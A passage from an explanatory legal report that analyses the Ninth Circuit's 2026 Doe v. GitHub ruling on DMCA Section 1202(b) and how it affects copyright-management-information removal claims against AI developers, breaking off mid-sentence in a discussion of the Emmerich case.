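# How the Doe v. GitHub ruling affects other copyright lawsuits against AI developers

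## What does Section 1202(b) forbid, and why do plaintiffs use it against AI developers?

In *Doe v. GitHub*, a US lawsuit filed in 2022, a group of programmers sued GitHub, the world's largest hosting service for open-source software, along with its owner Microsoft and the AI company OpenAI. The case concerns code written by GitHub Copilot, a large language model. Such a model is a program that learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text, here mostly code, and uses them to predict what comes next. The programmers complained that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code without their names and licence notices, which they said violated Section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the 1998 statute that updated US copyright law for the internet. On September 16, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected that claim. Judge Eric Miller (2026), in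 *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, wrote for the court that Copilot creates new works that never contained the missing information.

Authors, visual artists, music publishers and news publishers have brought similar claims against other AI developers, many of them in California or New York. The location matters because a federal appeals court binds only the trial courts in its own region. California is in the Ninth Circuit and New York is in the Second.

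### What the statute protects

Section 1202(b) protects certain information attached to a work, called copyright management information (CMI), while ordinary copyright law protects the work itself. The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 1202* defines CMI to include a work's title, the names of its author and copyright owner, the contents of a copyright notice, the terms and conditions for using the work, and numbers or links that refer to any of these. The information must accompany a copy, performance or display of the work. CMI excludes personal data about the work's users.

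In a news article, the headline, byline, copyright line and link to the publisher's terms of use are CMI, but the reporting itself is not. In source code, CMI is usually in a block of comments at the top of the file, where the programmer gives a name, a year and a licence. Many open-source licences let anyone use or change the code if every copy includes the licence, the author's name and the copyright notice. If someone deletes that block, the code still works, but readers can't tell from the file who owns it or how they may use it. CMI can also be invisible. In *Stevens v. CoreLogic, Inc*, Judge Marsha Berzon (2018) describes how the metadata in a digital photograph can hold the photographer's name and any restrictions on use.

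Section 1202 arose from concern about perfect digital copies. *Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026) traces the law to a 1995 report by a Clinton administration working group, written when the internet had begun to spread such copies around the world at almost no cost. People who received a copy without its credits could not tell whom to ask for permission or whom to pay. A first bill stalled in Congress, largely over the separate question of whether internet providers should be liable for their users' infringements. Two international copyright treaties then gave Congress a reason to return to the subject.

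### What a plaintiff has to prove

Section 1202(b) contains three prohibitions, and each applies only to people who act without the authority of the copyright owner or the law:

1. Nobody may intentionally remove or alter CMI.
2. Nobody may distribute CMI knowing that someone has removed or altered it without authority. A false credit line that a website knowingly passes on would be an example.
3. Nobody may distribute or publicly perform works, or distribute copies of them, knowing that someone has removed or altered their CMI without authority.

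This report calls a claim under any of the three a "removal claim". All three require two kinds of knowledge, which lawyers call "double scienter". First, the defendant must have removed the CMI on purpose or known that it was missing or altered. Second, the defendant must have known, or had reasonable grounds to know, that the act would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" copyright infringement. This report calls the second requirement the "link to infringement". An office worker who crops a photographer's name off a picture to fit it on a slide has removed CMI intentionally, but may have had no reason to think that anyone would infringe because of it.

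Congress took Section 1202's link to infringement from the WIPO Copyright Treaty. Berzon recounts that the treaty's 1996 draft would have outlawed any knowing, unauthorised removal. Delegates asked for a connection to an infringing purpose, and the negotiators added the words that Section 1202 now contains. Marybeth Peters, then head of the US Copyright Office, told Congress that the provisions "do not apply to those who act innocently".

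Two appeals courts have considered, on very different facts, what a plaintiff must show to link the removal of CMI to infringement. In *Stevens*, two photographers of houses sued CoreLogic, whose software stores property listings. The software shrank each uploaded photograph to save space, using standard code that could not carry the metadata across. The photographers argued that without metadata they would find it harder to catch infringers. Judge Berzon answered that this is possible whenever CMI is removed, so if it were enough, the statute's required link to infringement would add nothing. A plaintiff must instead offer evidence from which one can infer that later infringement is likely, though it need not be certain. An established pattern of conduct that the defendant was aware of is one example. The Ninth Circuit later amended the opinion to also cover a defendant who "had reasonable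 grounds to be aware", according to vLex's *Stevens v. CoreLogic, Inc*.

Neither photographer in *Stevens* offered evidence of ever having used metadata to detect an infringement, and one testified that he had not realised a person could read it from a picture on the internet. CoreLogic therefore won at summary judgment, which a judge grants without trial when the evidence leaves no material fact in dispute. The GitHub programmers lost earlier, on a motion to dismiss, in which the defendant argues that the complaint describes no violation even if everything in it is true, or that the court lacks jurisdiction. Because of this difference, a plaintiff with better records than the photographers had could still win under *Stevens*, but better records would not help a plaintiff whose complaint describes the same conduct as the programmers' did.

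The other leading case, *Mango v. BuzzFeed*, reached the Second Circuit in 2020. Gregory Mango, a freelance photographer, took a picture of Raymond Parker, the lead figure in a discrimination suit against New York City. He licensed it to the *New York Post*, which printed his name beneath it, according to Nova Southeastern University's *Buzz Kill! Court Affirms Buzzfeed’s Liability for Removing Copyright Information from Photograph*. A BuzzFeed reporter downloaded the picture, and BuzzFeed ran it with a credit to Parker's law firm. BuzzFeed accepted liability for infringing the copyright but contested the removal claim, arguing that it had no reason to expect anyone else to infringe.

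That defence failed because a plaintiff does not have to prove that the defendant knew third parties would later infringe (Justia, *Mango v. Buzzfeed, Inc*, 2020). The court reasoned that the false credit concealed BuzzFeed's own infringement by implying that the company had permission to publish, according to the law firm Finnegan (2020).

The two rulings can be reconciled because their facts differ. In *Mango*, BuzzFeed had admitted infringement and had published a credit that concealed it. The photographers in *Stevens* could not identify any infringement that the missing metadata had helped or was likely to help. Ardalan (2021), in *Copyright News*, notes that the Second Circuit distinguished *Stevens* rather than rejecting it. Still, *Mango* may offer a shorter route for someone suing an AI developer. The plaintiff can argue that the developer's own unlicensed copying was the infringement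 and that the missing credits helped to conceal it, but this argument works only if the copying was unlawful.

### Why the claim attracts plaintiffs

Most copyright suits against AI developers are mainly about infringement, which means copying or distributing protected expression without permission or a legal excuse. Developers usually plead fair use, a defence that makes some unlicensed copying lawful. Courts decide fair use case by case, considering factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. In 2025 two trial judges in California accepted the defence for training language models on books, though one stressed that the plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments.

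A removal claim is legally separate from an infringement claim. Bersh notes that a pirate who copies a work with every credit intact infringes the copyright but removes no CMI, while someone with a licence to copy may infringe nothing and still face a removal claim for dropping the credits. The second example fits the complaint of open-source programmers, who have already given the public permission to copy their code on certain conditions and object when those conditions are breached. The GitHub plaintiffs therefore did not allege infringement, and sued under the DMCA and for breach of contract.

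Courts have disagreed about whether fair use is a defence to a removal claim. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by book authors, a California trial judge held in 2025 that a finding of fair use rules out a violation of Section 1202. Ten years earlier, a New Jersey trial judge had held the opposite in a case about a photograph, reasoning that a defendant whose own use is fair may still have meant to help someone else infringe. Bersh thinks Section 1202 is far too broad for language models and counts the lack of a recognised fair use defence among its main dangers.

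Section 1202 claims also appeal to plaintiffs because they may not require copyright registration. Owners of US works generally have to register with the Copyright Office before they can sue for infringement, but trial courts in Arizona and New York have declined to apply registration rules to Section 1202 claims. This helps programmers who update a project every week and websites that publish all day, since few people register every piece of work as it appears. Opponents think it also invites abuse. Authors Alliance (2025), a nonprofit that supports authors who want their work to circulate widely, warned in a brief supporting GitHub that because the section requires neither registration nor proof of ownership, a broad reading would "open the floodgates to opportunistic litigation". It gave the example of an essay by the novelist Jonathan Lethem, composed of other writers' sentences without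 conventional attribution.

Then there is the money. Under Section 1203 of the U.S. Code, a successful plaintiff may choose statutory damages, a sum that the court sets within fixed limits, in place of actual losses and the violator's profits. For Section 1202 the range is $2,500 to $25,000 "for each violation". Suppose that a developer stripped the bylines and copyright notices from 10,000 news articles and that each article counts as one violation:

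- Minimum: 10,000 × $2,500 = $25 million
- Maximum: 10,000 × $25,000 = $250 million

This total depends on what counts as one violation, which Section 1203 does not define. If a court treated a single run of a data-cleaning program as one violation, the developer would owe at most $25,000 for the whole batch. If each article went through three runs and the court counted each run separately for each article, the range would triple to between $75 million and $750 million. Bersh cites a commentator who criticized one court for multiplying damages by the number of times people had viewed a video. Counting by article also assumes that the plaintiff can prove removal and both kinds of knowledge for all 10,000 articles. The judge may reduce the award, even to nothing, if the developer proves that it did not know and had no reason to believe that it was breaking the law.

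Despite these large uncertainties, the threat is credible because developers collect works in enormous numbers and the minimum applies to every violation, however small the harm. The court may also award legal fees, issue injunctions and order the modification or destruction of a "device or product involved in the violation". It is unsettled whether a trained model would count as such a product, and few companies would want to be the defendant in the case that decides it.

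A plaintiff can seek statutory damages without proving a financial loss, but must still have standing, the constitutional requirement that anyone who sues in federal court show a concrete injury or a substantial risk of one. The Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that a violation of a statute is not enough by itself. Levi and Broitman's *Digital Millennium Copyright Act Claims in AI-Training Cases* describes how this requirement affected Raw Story and AlterNet, two news publishers that sued OpenAI for removing CMI from articles in its training data. Like the programmers, the publishers did not allege infringement. In November 2024 a New York trial judge, Colleen McMahon, dismissed their suit for lack of standing. In her view, the publishers' real grievance was that OpenAI had used their articles without paying, and Section 1202(b) gives no remedy for that.

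On December 4, 2026, the Second Circuit vacated the dismissal of Raw Story's case, Raw Story (2026) reported. The GitHub programmers had also established standing, since the Ninth Circuit found that they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. However, standing only gets a plaintiff into court, and the programmers still lost.

### Outputs and inputs

Plaintiffs have two theories about when the forbidden removal happens. Under the **output theory**, the violation occurs when a language model's answer reproduces a work without the work's CMI. For instance, a user asks Copilot for a function, and Copilot supplies one that matches a file in a public project almost word for word, without the author's name or the licence. The programmers' complaint included examples of copies it called "essentially verbatim".

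Under the **input theory**, the developer violates the section earlier, by removing CMI from copies of works while preparing training data. For example, a developer might download a news article and remove the byline and copyright notice before training. Raw Story and AlterNet allege essentially this. If they are right, the violation was complete before ChatGPT answered any questions, whether or not the model ever repeated their reporting.

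The GitHub programmers alleged both. Their opening brief on appeal, *Doe 1 Appellant Brief April 9 2025* (2025), has one heading on the intentional removal of CMI from their licensed code and another on the distribution of copies without it. The Ninth Circuit ruled only on outputs because it held that the programmers had forfeited the input theory.

The two theories require different proof. Anyone with an account can try to get a chatbot to produce a copy and save the result. But usually only people inside the company can see what a developer's software deleted from its training data. An outsider is most likely to learn this through discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence between the parties, which a plaintiff may never reach if the judge grants a motion to dismiss.

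## What did the Ninth Circuit decide in Doe v. GitHub, and what did it leave open?

The programmers sued in November 2022, bringing about a dozen claims and valuing one at $9 billion. Nearly four years later only three claims were left, and the Ninth Circuit had to rule on just one, the removal claim. The scope of its ruling depends a good deal on how the case shrank.

### The complaint and the evidence of copying

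The programmers sued under pseudonyms and asked to represent everyone in the United States who had put copyrighted code in a public GitHub project under one of the common open-source licences. Nearly everyone in this very large group could expect that Copilot had learned from their work. Miller recounts that the companies allegedly trained it on billions of lines of code, including code from "all available public GitHub repositories".

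To reach $9 billion, the programmers assumed that each of Copilot's about 1.2 million users had received just one unlawful output. They counted three violations of Section 1202 per output, because each lacked the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence terms. At the statutory minimum of $2,500 per violation, that makes 1.2 million × 3 × $2,500 = $9 billion.

For their case to proceed, the programmers had to show that Copilot repeated code. One of their first examples was a short JavaScript function that checks whether a number is even. Given the opening line, OpenAI's model Codex produced code that closely matched an exercise in Marijn Haverbeke's textbook *Eloquent JavaScript*, including the lines that test the answer, and did not credit Haverbeke. The programmers also cited GitHub's own research, in which it estimated that about 1% of Copilot's suggestions contained a stretch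 of code longer than roughly 150 characters (two or three lines) that matched the training data. Copilot makes so many suggestions that 1% of them is still a large number.

The plaintiffs also alleged that early versions of Copilot sometimes produced licence text and copyright notices along with code, until the companies changed the program to stop this. If true, the allegation could be important, because it would mean that someone had decided users should not see these credits, and that their absence was not just a side effect of how language models work.

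### Judge Tigar's dismissals

The case went to Jon Tigar, a federal trial judge in Northern California, who ruled on three successive versions of the complaint.

His first ruling, in May 2023, was mostly about standing. Haverbeke was not a plaintiff, and the 1% estimate covered everybody's code. The programmers could not seek money for past harm because they had failed to "identify any instance of Copilot reproducing Plaintiffs' licensed code", as Tigar later summarised the point in *Doe 1 v. GitHub, Inc* (2024). They could still seek an injunction, a court order to stop the conduct, which requires only a sufficient risk of future harm. The core of the removal claim survived the ruling.

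The programmers then tested Copilot on their own code. In an amended complaint, three of the five showed outputs that resembled programs they had written, and in January 2024 Tigar accepted that those three could seek damages. But the examples also gave the defendants a new argument, because the outputs differed in small ways from the originals. Tigar dismissed the removal claim for that reason but allowed the programmers to try again. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarises the reasoning in a slide presentation, saying that there was no violation because Copilot's snippets were not identical to the open-source programs.

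In their third attempt, the programmers had to show that Copilot was likely to produce identical copies. They cited a study by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, which found that larger language models repeat more of their training data. They also pointed out that users could switch off GitHub's filter for blocking suggestions that match public code. Tigar was not persuaded. The study also reported that Copilot rarely repeats memorised code in ordinary use, and that most repetition happens when a user supplies a long excerpt that is already very similar to the training data. On June 24, 2024, he dismissed the removal claim with prejudice, so the programmers could not amend it again.

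The programmers went into the appeal with examples of near copies of their own code and an argument that exact copies would follow. The trial judge had found the argument too weak and the near copies insufficient.

### The split over identicality

Tigar had applied the identicality requirement, which *How A 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos* (Sinatra, 2024) describes as a rule that the work from which someone allegedly removed CMI must be identical to the original. Neither "identical" nor "identicality" appears in Section 1202(b), and trial courts had disagreed about whether to read the requirement into it.

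A California court applied it in 2020, for example, in *Kirk Kara v. Western Stone & Metal*. A jewellery designer engraved its name on its rings, and a retailer sold rings that looked much like them but lacked the engraving. The judge thought the designs might well be similar enough for copyright infringement, but dismissed the removal claim because the retailer had not made identical copies and then taken the name off.

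In 2023, a Texas judge declined to adopt the identicality requirement in *ADR International v. Institute for Supply Management*, a dispute over training materials, because the statute does not contain it. Under this reading, a defendant who takes someone's materials, deletes the credits and then revises the text can still face a removal claim.

The defendants in *Doe v. GitHub* argued for the requirement in a motion to dismiss that HackerNoon reproduced. They said that without it, nearly every plaintiff with an infringement claim could add a removal claim under Section 1202. Infringement suits often concern works that are similar but not identical, and an imitation seldom carries the original author's name, so the missing name alone would be enough to support a removal claim.

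Their motion cited *Kelly v. Arriba Soft*, a 1999 California decision about an image search engine that displayed small versions of a photographer's pictures without the text that had surrounded them on his website. The judge held that the law covers the removal of CMI from "a plaintiff's product or original work". This differs slightly from identicality, because the judge in *Kelly* asked what the defendant had removed the information from, while the judge in *Kirk Kara* compared the finished product with the original. A copy with its credits cut off will usually satisfy both tests, so trial courts seldom had reason to distinguish them. The difference matters for language models because they can produce text that matches the original without anyone having edited a copy of it.

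### The appeal

A plaintiff normally has to wait until a case ends to appeal. Federal law makes an exception if the trial judge certifies that an order involves a controlling question of law on which there is substantial ground for disagreement, and that an immediate appeal may help end the case sooner. Tigar certified his order on September 27, 2024 and paused the rest of the case. The Ninth Circuit then agreed to hear the appeal. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github* gives the question presented as whether the first and third prohibitions in Section 1202(b), on removing CMI and on distributing works without it, "impose an 'identicality' requirement". But in this kind of appeal, the court reviews the whole order and may decide it on another ground.

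The programmers based their argument against the requirement on the text of Section 1202(b), its place in the statute and its purpose. They said Congress had prohibited the removal of "any" CMI and had not limited the prohibition to identical copies. They also warned that the requirement would make the law easy to evade, since someone could strip the credits from a program, change a trivial detail and escape liability.

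The Authors Guild, the Association of American Publishers, the News/Media Alliance and an international association of scientific publishers filed a joint brief supporting the plaintiffs. The outcome matters to these groups because a strict identicality requirement would exclude many outputs that reproduce books and news articles with some changes. Such works are much longer than code snippets, so a model is more likely to reproduce them with changes than word for word. Another trade group, ACT | The App Association, filed a brief supporting neither party.

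GitHub and Microsoft filed one brief and OpenAI filed another. *Microsoft, OpenAI Ask 9th Circ. To Toss Coders' DMCA Claims* (Weld, 2025) reports that the companies defended Tigar's ruling but also argued that the coders had alleged only hypothetical injuries. If the court had agreed about the injuries, it would have had no power to decide the identicality question or anything else about Section 1202.

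Several outside groups supported the defendants for reasons that had little to do with Copilot. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that filed jointly with Public Knowledge, was worried about ordinary users and creators. In an explanation of its brief, EFF (2025) warned that the programmers' reading would create "a freestanding right of attribution". US copyright law gives most authors no general right to be named. Someone who writes a new work that resembles an older one may or may not infringe its copyright, depending on what they took and why, but they have no separate duty to add the older author's credits. EFF thought the programmers were in effect asking for such a duty.

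Authors Alliance argued that Section 1202(b) covers exact copies and large excerpts but not new adaptations. A group of intellectual property professors also asked the court to affirm.

Two technology industry groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Chamber of Progress, filed a joint brief. In CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), John Lee summarises two main arguments from it. The first is that Section 1202(b) does not require anyone to put CMI on a new work simply because it resembles an old one. The second is that training a coding model on public code is fair use. Lee writes that the court adopted the groups' position, but this is true only of the first argument. The programmers had not sued for infringement, and the court's holdings concern standing, outputs and forfeiture, not fair use.

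At oral argument in San Francisco on February 11, 2026, the judges pressed the programmers' lawyer, Jesse Panuccio, on both injury and evidence. Miller told him that the programmers needed a "nonspeculative, realistic possibility" that Copilot would reproduce their code without credit, Courthouse News reported. Panuccio answered that the evidence was in a GitHub repository, including code that the companies had allegedly put into Copilot after removing its CMI. He said that copying the code and stripping its CMI were violations in themselves, and that the defendants had then "trained these programs to ignore or remove the CMI".

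By then, Panuccio was making something close to an argument about inputs. The removal he described happened before any user asked Copilot a question, but the case had reached the Ninth Circuit over how closely outputs must match.

### Why the programmers had standing

Miller wrote for a panel that included Sidney Thomas and Stanley Blumenfeld, and no one dissented. Despite the doubts at the hearing, the panel held that the programmers had standing because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury.

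The injury the programmers alleged was mostly in the future. According to Miller, they believed that Copilot "may reproduce their code without attribution" and alleged that this would be unlawful. He recounts three allegations that support the risk: Copilot was trained on all public GitHub projects, including theirs; it sometimes produced identical copies of training code, which became more likely as the model grew; and it had already produced near copies of code by the proposed class representatives.

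The holding on standing makes it harder for AI developers to argue that the risk of an uncredited copy is too speculative to support a lawsuit, at least when the plaintiffs can show outputs resembling their own work. It is not a finding that Copilot often copies code, because the case had not got past a motion to dismiss. The holding also let the panel decide the Section 1202(b) claim, which the programmers lost.

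### Why an output that never held CMI has lost none

The panel read "remove or alter" in the first prohibition to require that the CMI be removed from a copy of an existing protected work. It concluded that the programmers' own allegations about Copilot ruled out such a removal.

According to the complaint, Copilot supplies the "most statistically likely completion" of whatever the user has typed. Suppose it writes twenty lines that match a file on GitHub whose header names its author. On this account, Copilot predicted the lines piece by piece rather than copying the file and deleting the header, and the file on GitHub still has its header. The panel held that Copilot and Codex "create new works that never contained that information", so they could not have removed it from those works.

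The programmers' other main allegation, under the third prohibition, was that the companies distributed copies of code knowing that someone had removed the CMI. This allegation also depends on removal, because if no one removed the CMI, the companies could not have known of a removal when they passed the output on to users.

Under the court's rule, as quoted by CCIA, plaintiffs must allege that the defendants removed or altered CMI "from copies of existing protected works". Alleging that "a similar or derivative work does not include the CMI" is not enough without facts showing that someone removed or altered it.

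The phrase "new works" is open to criticism because the programmers alleged that some outputs were identical to the training code. In copyright law, a reproduction is normally a copy however someone makes it. For example, a person who types out a novel from memory has copied the novel. Calling the result a new work seems strange, and a court hearing an infringement claim might well refuse to do so.

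The panel's conclusion doesn't really depend on the phrase, though. Section 1202(b) prohibits the act of removing CMI, and a copy without CMI is only one possible result of that act. If the person typing out the novel leaves off the author's name, they have probably infringed the copyright, but it is hard to identify any copy from which they removed the name. The author can sue them for infringement. The programmers had chosen not to bring that claim, in which fair use would have mattered much more and the missing credits less.

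The allegation that the companies changed Copilot so that it would stop showing licence text is harder to square with the panel's reading. If early versions did produce the text and an engineer then suppressed it, "remove" is a natural word for what the engineer did. But on the panel's reading, it matters where the change was made. Training a model not to write notices changes what it writes in future, and does not take a notice off any existing copy. Plaintiffs would have a better case against software that first produced a complete file, with its header, and then deleted the header before showing the file to the user.

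### What became of the identicality requirement

The panel upheld Tigar's dismissal but required removal from an existing copy, not identicality. Its test is closer to the old rule in *Kelly* than to the one in *Kirk Kara*, and it leads to different results from the identicality requirement in at least two situations.

In the first, a company downloads an open-source program, deletes the author's header, renames the variables and publishes the result as its own. A strict identicality requirement would defeat the claim because the published version differs from the original. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, the author can allege that the company removed CMI from an existing copy, and the later changes to the code do not undo the removal. CCIA is pleased with the ruling but acknowledges that it does not automatically protect substantially similar works from DMCA claims.

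In the second, Copilot predicts a passage that matches someone's code character for character. This output would satisfy the identicality requirement, but it does not satisfy the Ninth Circuit's test without further facts. The programmers had alleged identical copies and still lost. A removal claim also does not require an exact match.

In the second situation, the ruling helps AI developers more than some defenders of the identicality requirement had proposed. Six months before the decision, Bersh urged courts to adopt the requirement for language models so that liability would remain for outputs that exactly match training data. Bersh argued that in such cases the removal of CMI is clear and the developer could have avoided it by technical means. The panel left less room for liability than Bersh proposed, because it did not treat a match as proof that anything was removed.

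EFF had already defended the identicality requirement when explaining its brief, arguing that Section 1202 applies when CMI disappears from an existing work, not when it is "simply missing from a new one". The Ninth Circuit adopted that theory as its test.

CCIA reports that the court also qualified its ruling by recognising that similarity between two works can be circumstantial evidence that someone removed CMI. Plaintiffs often prove removal this way because they seldom see it happen. For example, if a website publishes a photograph that matches a photographer's picture in every detail except for the credit in the corner, the obvious explanation is that someone cropped the credited picture, and the photographer doesn't need a witness to prove it.

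A Texas case about derivative works shows how such an inference can allow a claim to proceed even when the works differ. Mealey's (2018) reported that a federal judge in Houston refused to end a removal claim by Preston Wood & Associates, an architecture firm, against UL Inc. The judge was sceptical of UL's assertion that it had created the disputed works "from scratch". If UL had started from the firm's plans, the firm's CMI must have been removed at some point.

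The inference from similarity is weaker against a language model, because a model can repeat a passage that appeared many times in its training data. The programmers had described Copilot as working this way. Their near-verbatim examples were good evidence that Copilot had learned from their code, but poor evidence that it had removed their names from a copy while answering a user. A plaintiff who wants to use the court's qualification will probably need more, such as signs that a product copied a stored document or that a filter deleted a notice from a finished answer.

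### Why the court did not consider the input theory

The input theory would have given the programmers a more direct way to show removal from an existing copy, since a stripped training copy must once have had CMI. Contreras's summary of the case lists first the programmers' claim that, to train Copilot, GitHub had removed CMI from software stored on its own site.

The panel declined to consider the programmers' theory about inputs because they had forfeited it, meaning they had lost the right to argue it by not raising it properly and in time. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, the Ninth Circuit found that the programmers had not given sufficient notice that they wished to pursue the theory. Courts apply the forfeiture rule partly so that the other side knows what it has to answer, and partly because an appeals court reviews decisions that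 a lower court has already made.

This is understandable given the course of the litigation. Tigar's dismissals and the certified appeal both dealt with whether Copilot's outputs matched the programmers' code. On appeal, the programmers accused the companies of intentionally removing CMI from their licensed code, but they did so in their account of the facts, and their legal argument began with identicality. Panuccio spoke of copying and stripping code at the hearing, five months after the written arguments were complete.

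The omission probably hurt the programmers' case. The identicality requirement had been their main obstacle, but an input claim could meet it fairly easily, since a training copy that has lost only its header is otherwise identical to the original. The input theory also fits almost exactly the test that the Ninth Circuit adopted instead, removal from an existing copy. An input claim might even have supported the claim about outputs. If the companies had removed CMI from the training copies, the programmers could have argued that the companies later distributed the code through Copilot knowing that its CMI "has been removed". The companies could still have replied that an output is not the copy they had stripped, but the programmers could at least have identified a removal.

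The panel did not decide whether the input theory is correct, because the programmers had forfeited it. Other plaintiffs who raise the theory properly therefore do not have to overcome a ruling against it. Even if the programmers had preserved the argument, they would have had to prove what the companies deleted and why, and to show the link to infringement that the photographers in *Stevens* failed to show.

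### What is left of the case

The programmers still have two claims for breach of contract, which were not part of the appeal. One is that the companies broke the open-source licences by using the code without giving credit. The other concerns GitHub's own terms, which let it host and display users' code but not sell it. The programmers say charging for Copilot amounts to selling the code.

Neither claim depends on showing that a credit was removed. If a licence requires a credit with every copy, leaving the credit out can breach it, even if there was no credit to remove. The programmers would instead have to show that the licence applied to what Copilot did and that the breach harmed them. Contract law offers no statutory damages, and a missing credit may be hard to value when the author gave the code away. The claims could still matter to AI developers if the programmers won an order requiring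 Copilot to include credit.

The removal claim is over unless the Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court revives it. The programmers had 14 days to ask for a rehearing by the same panel or a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges, unless the court gave them more time. If they didn't file a rehearing petition, they have until December 15, 2026, 90 days after the judgment, to ask the Supreme Court to take the case, though a justice can extend that deadline. As of early December, neither request seems to have been publicly reported.

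## Which removal claims does the ruling defeat, and in which courts?

Miller's opinion is marked "FOR PUBLICATION", which makes it binding precedent. Federal trial judges in Alaska, Arizona, California, Hawaii, Idaho, Montana, Nevada, Oregon and Washington must now follow its reading of Section 1202(b), and so must later three-judge panels of the Ninth Circuit. Only a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges, the Supreme Court or Congress can change the rule. The opinion became binding when the court filed it, so trial judges need not wait to see whether the programmers seek further review.

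The day after the ruling, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, cited it in a California trial court. Anthropic told the judge that the ruling was relevant to a removal claim that music publishers had brought against the company, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). The judge must follow the rule but still has to decide whether it defeats the publishers' claim.

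The rule also applies to people who have nothing to do with AI. A programmer in Seattle who writes code resembling someone else's has the same defence as GitHub, unless they started from a copy and deleted the credits. *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026) therefore presents the ruling as a win for internet users and programmers, not for AI companies.

A precedent settles what the law requires but not how a particular product works. Because the case was at the motion-to-dismiss stage, the panel accepted the complaint's description of Copilot as a program that predicts code. If another plaintiff in California describes a product that works differently, the same rule may lead to a different result.

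### What judges elsewhere may do with it

A judge in New York or Texas may adopt the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, reach the same result for other reasons, or reject both. Courts have responded in all three ways to an older Ninth Circuit copyright rule. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that a website does not display a picture, under copyright law, if it embeds a copy stored on someone else's server. Judge Stephen Higginson (2026), in *Emmerich Newspapers, Inc. v. Particle Media, Inc.*, recounts that trial judges in New York and Texas declined to apply this "server test", while one in Mississippi adopted it.

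The Mississippi case went to the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. On August 27, 2026, the court found that the server test was on "weak statutory footing" and replaced it with a test based on who transmits the work. The new test will often produce the same result. Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor who had filed a brief in the case, doubts that the two circuits disagree in practice (Tushnet (2026), in *5th Circuit puts its own spin on the server test*).

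*Doe v. GitHub* could have a similar history. A New York judge might agree that Copilot's near copies do not violate Section 1202(b) but base that conclusion on the identicality requirement. The programmers would lose under either court's reasoning, but a plaintiff with an exact copy might win in New York and lose in California.

The court's location determines which circuit's law applies, and it need not be the defendant's home. Particle Media, the defendant in the Mississippi case, is a California company. Getty Images, a stock photography business, moved its case into the Ninth Circuit. It sued the image-model developer Stability AI in Delaware in 2023, then dropped that suit and refiled in California in August 2025. Judge Trina Thompson (2026) explains in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* that Stability AI had accepted the California court's jurisdiction.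 Plaintiffs who can choose now have a reason to bring claims about outputs outside the Ninth Circuit. Their options may be limited, because a court needs jurisdiction over the defendant and a contract may specify where the parties must sue.

### One article, four claims

Suppose a newspaper in Oregon publishes an article on its website with a headline, a byline and a copyright notice. An AI company then uses the article in one of four ways, and the newspaper sues in federal court in California.

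| What happens to the article | Provision | Does *Doe v. GitHub* defeat the claim? | Held or inferred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model regenerates it without the byline | 1202(b)(1) and (b)(3) | Yes, unless other facts show a removal | Held for code, inferred for news |
| A product fetches the live page and shows the text without the byline | 1202(b)(1), perhaps (b)(3) | Probably not, if software cut the byline from the fetched copy | Inferred |
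| A developer distributes a dataset of articles without their bylines | 1202(b)(3), and (b)(1) if the developer removed them | No | Inferred |
| A model adds a false credit or watermark | 1202(a) | No, but the newspaper must show intent | First part inferred; a trial judge held the second |

### A model regenerates the article

A user types the article's opening sentence into a chatbot, and the model generates the remaining paragraphs from its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, but omits the byline. The newspaper could sue under the first prohibition in Section 1202(b), on removing CMI, and the third, on distributing copies with the CMI removed.

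If the complaint alleges nothing more, both claims fail in the Ninth Circuit. The panel ruled on code, but applying its rule to journalism is a safe inference. The court reasoned that the output had never contained the missing information, which is equally true of an article. Even if the output matched an article exactly, the newspaper would need evidence of a deletion, such as company records of a filter that cut bylines from finished answers.

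Losing the removal claim may harm the newspaper less than it harmed the programmers. The newspaper has not given the public permission to copy its articles, so it can sue for infringement if it has registered them.

In other circuits, the newspaper can still argue that an exact copy without its byline is enough. Bersh favours this rule for language models and compares it to Section 1202's exception for some broadcasters, which applies when including CMI would be technically infeasible or cause financial hardship.

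A whole article that a model reproduces word for word also looks less like a new adaptation than like the "exact copies or large excerpts" that even Authors Alliance thinks the section covers. But the newspaper would still have to persuade the judge that a model removes a byline by failing to write one, and the Ninth Circuit's answer to this argument is hard to rebut using the statute's text.

### A product retrieves the live page

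Many AI products also use retrieval, which means they fetch existing documents to help answer a user's question. For example, when a user asks about speed bumps, the product might download the newspaper's page, extract the text and show several paragraphs without the byline.

A product that retrieves a web article with a byline downloads a copy of an existing work that includes CMI. Software that extracts the main text, leaving out menus and advertisements, may also discard the byline. That would be a removal from a copy in the ordinary sense of the word, so the Ninth Circuit's reason for rejecting the programmers' claim would not apply. This is an inference from the court's test, because the holding in *Doe v. GitHub* does not concern retrieval.

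The claim is weaker if the extracted text still had its byline and the model left it out of the answer. The developer would say that the model had again written new text that never contained a byline. The newspaper could reply that the model was working from a page fetched seconds earlier, not from patterns learned in training, and that long identical passages show copying, but this is better evidence of copying than of removal.

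The newspaper would therefore want to allege that the fetched copy included the byline, that the company's software deleted it before the text reached the model, and that the company designed or knew about this step. It would also need to connect the deletion to infringement. Its best evidence might be that the product gives users the whole article without credit or payment. If the product's answer names the newspaper and links to the article, the newspaper will find it harder to argue that the missing byline conceals anything.

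*Emmerich* is useful for thinking about retrieval, although it has nothing to do with language models. Emmerich publishes local newspapers in Mississippi, Arkansas and Louisiana. Particle runs NewsBreak, a news app and website that collects articles from many publishers. Higginson describes two ways in which the app showed Emmerich's articles:

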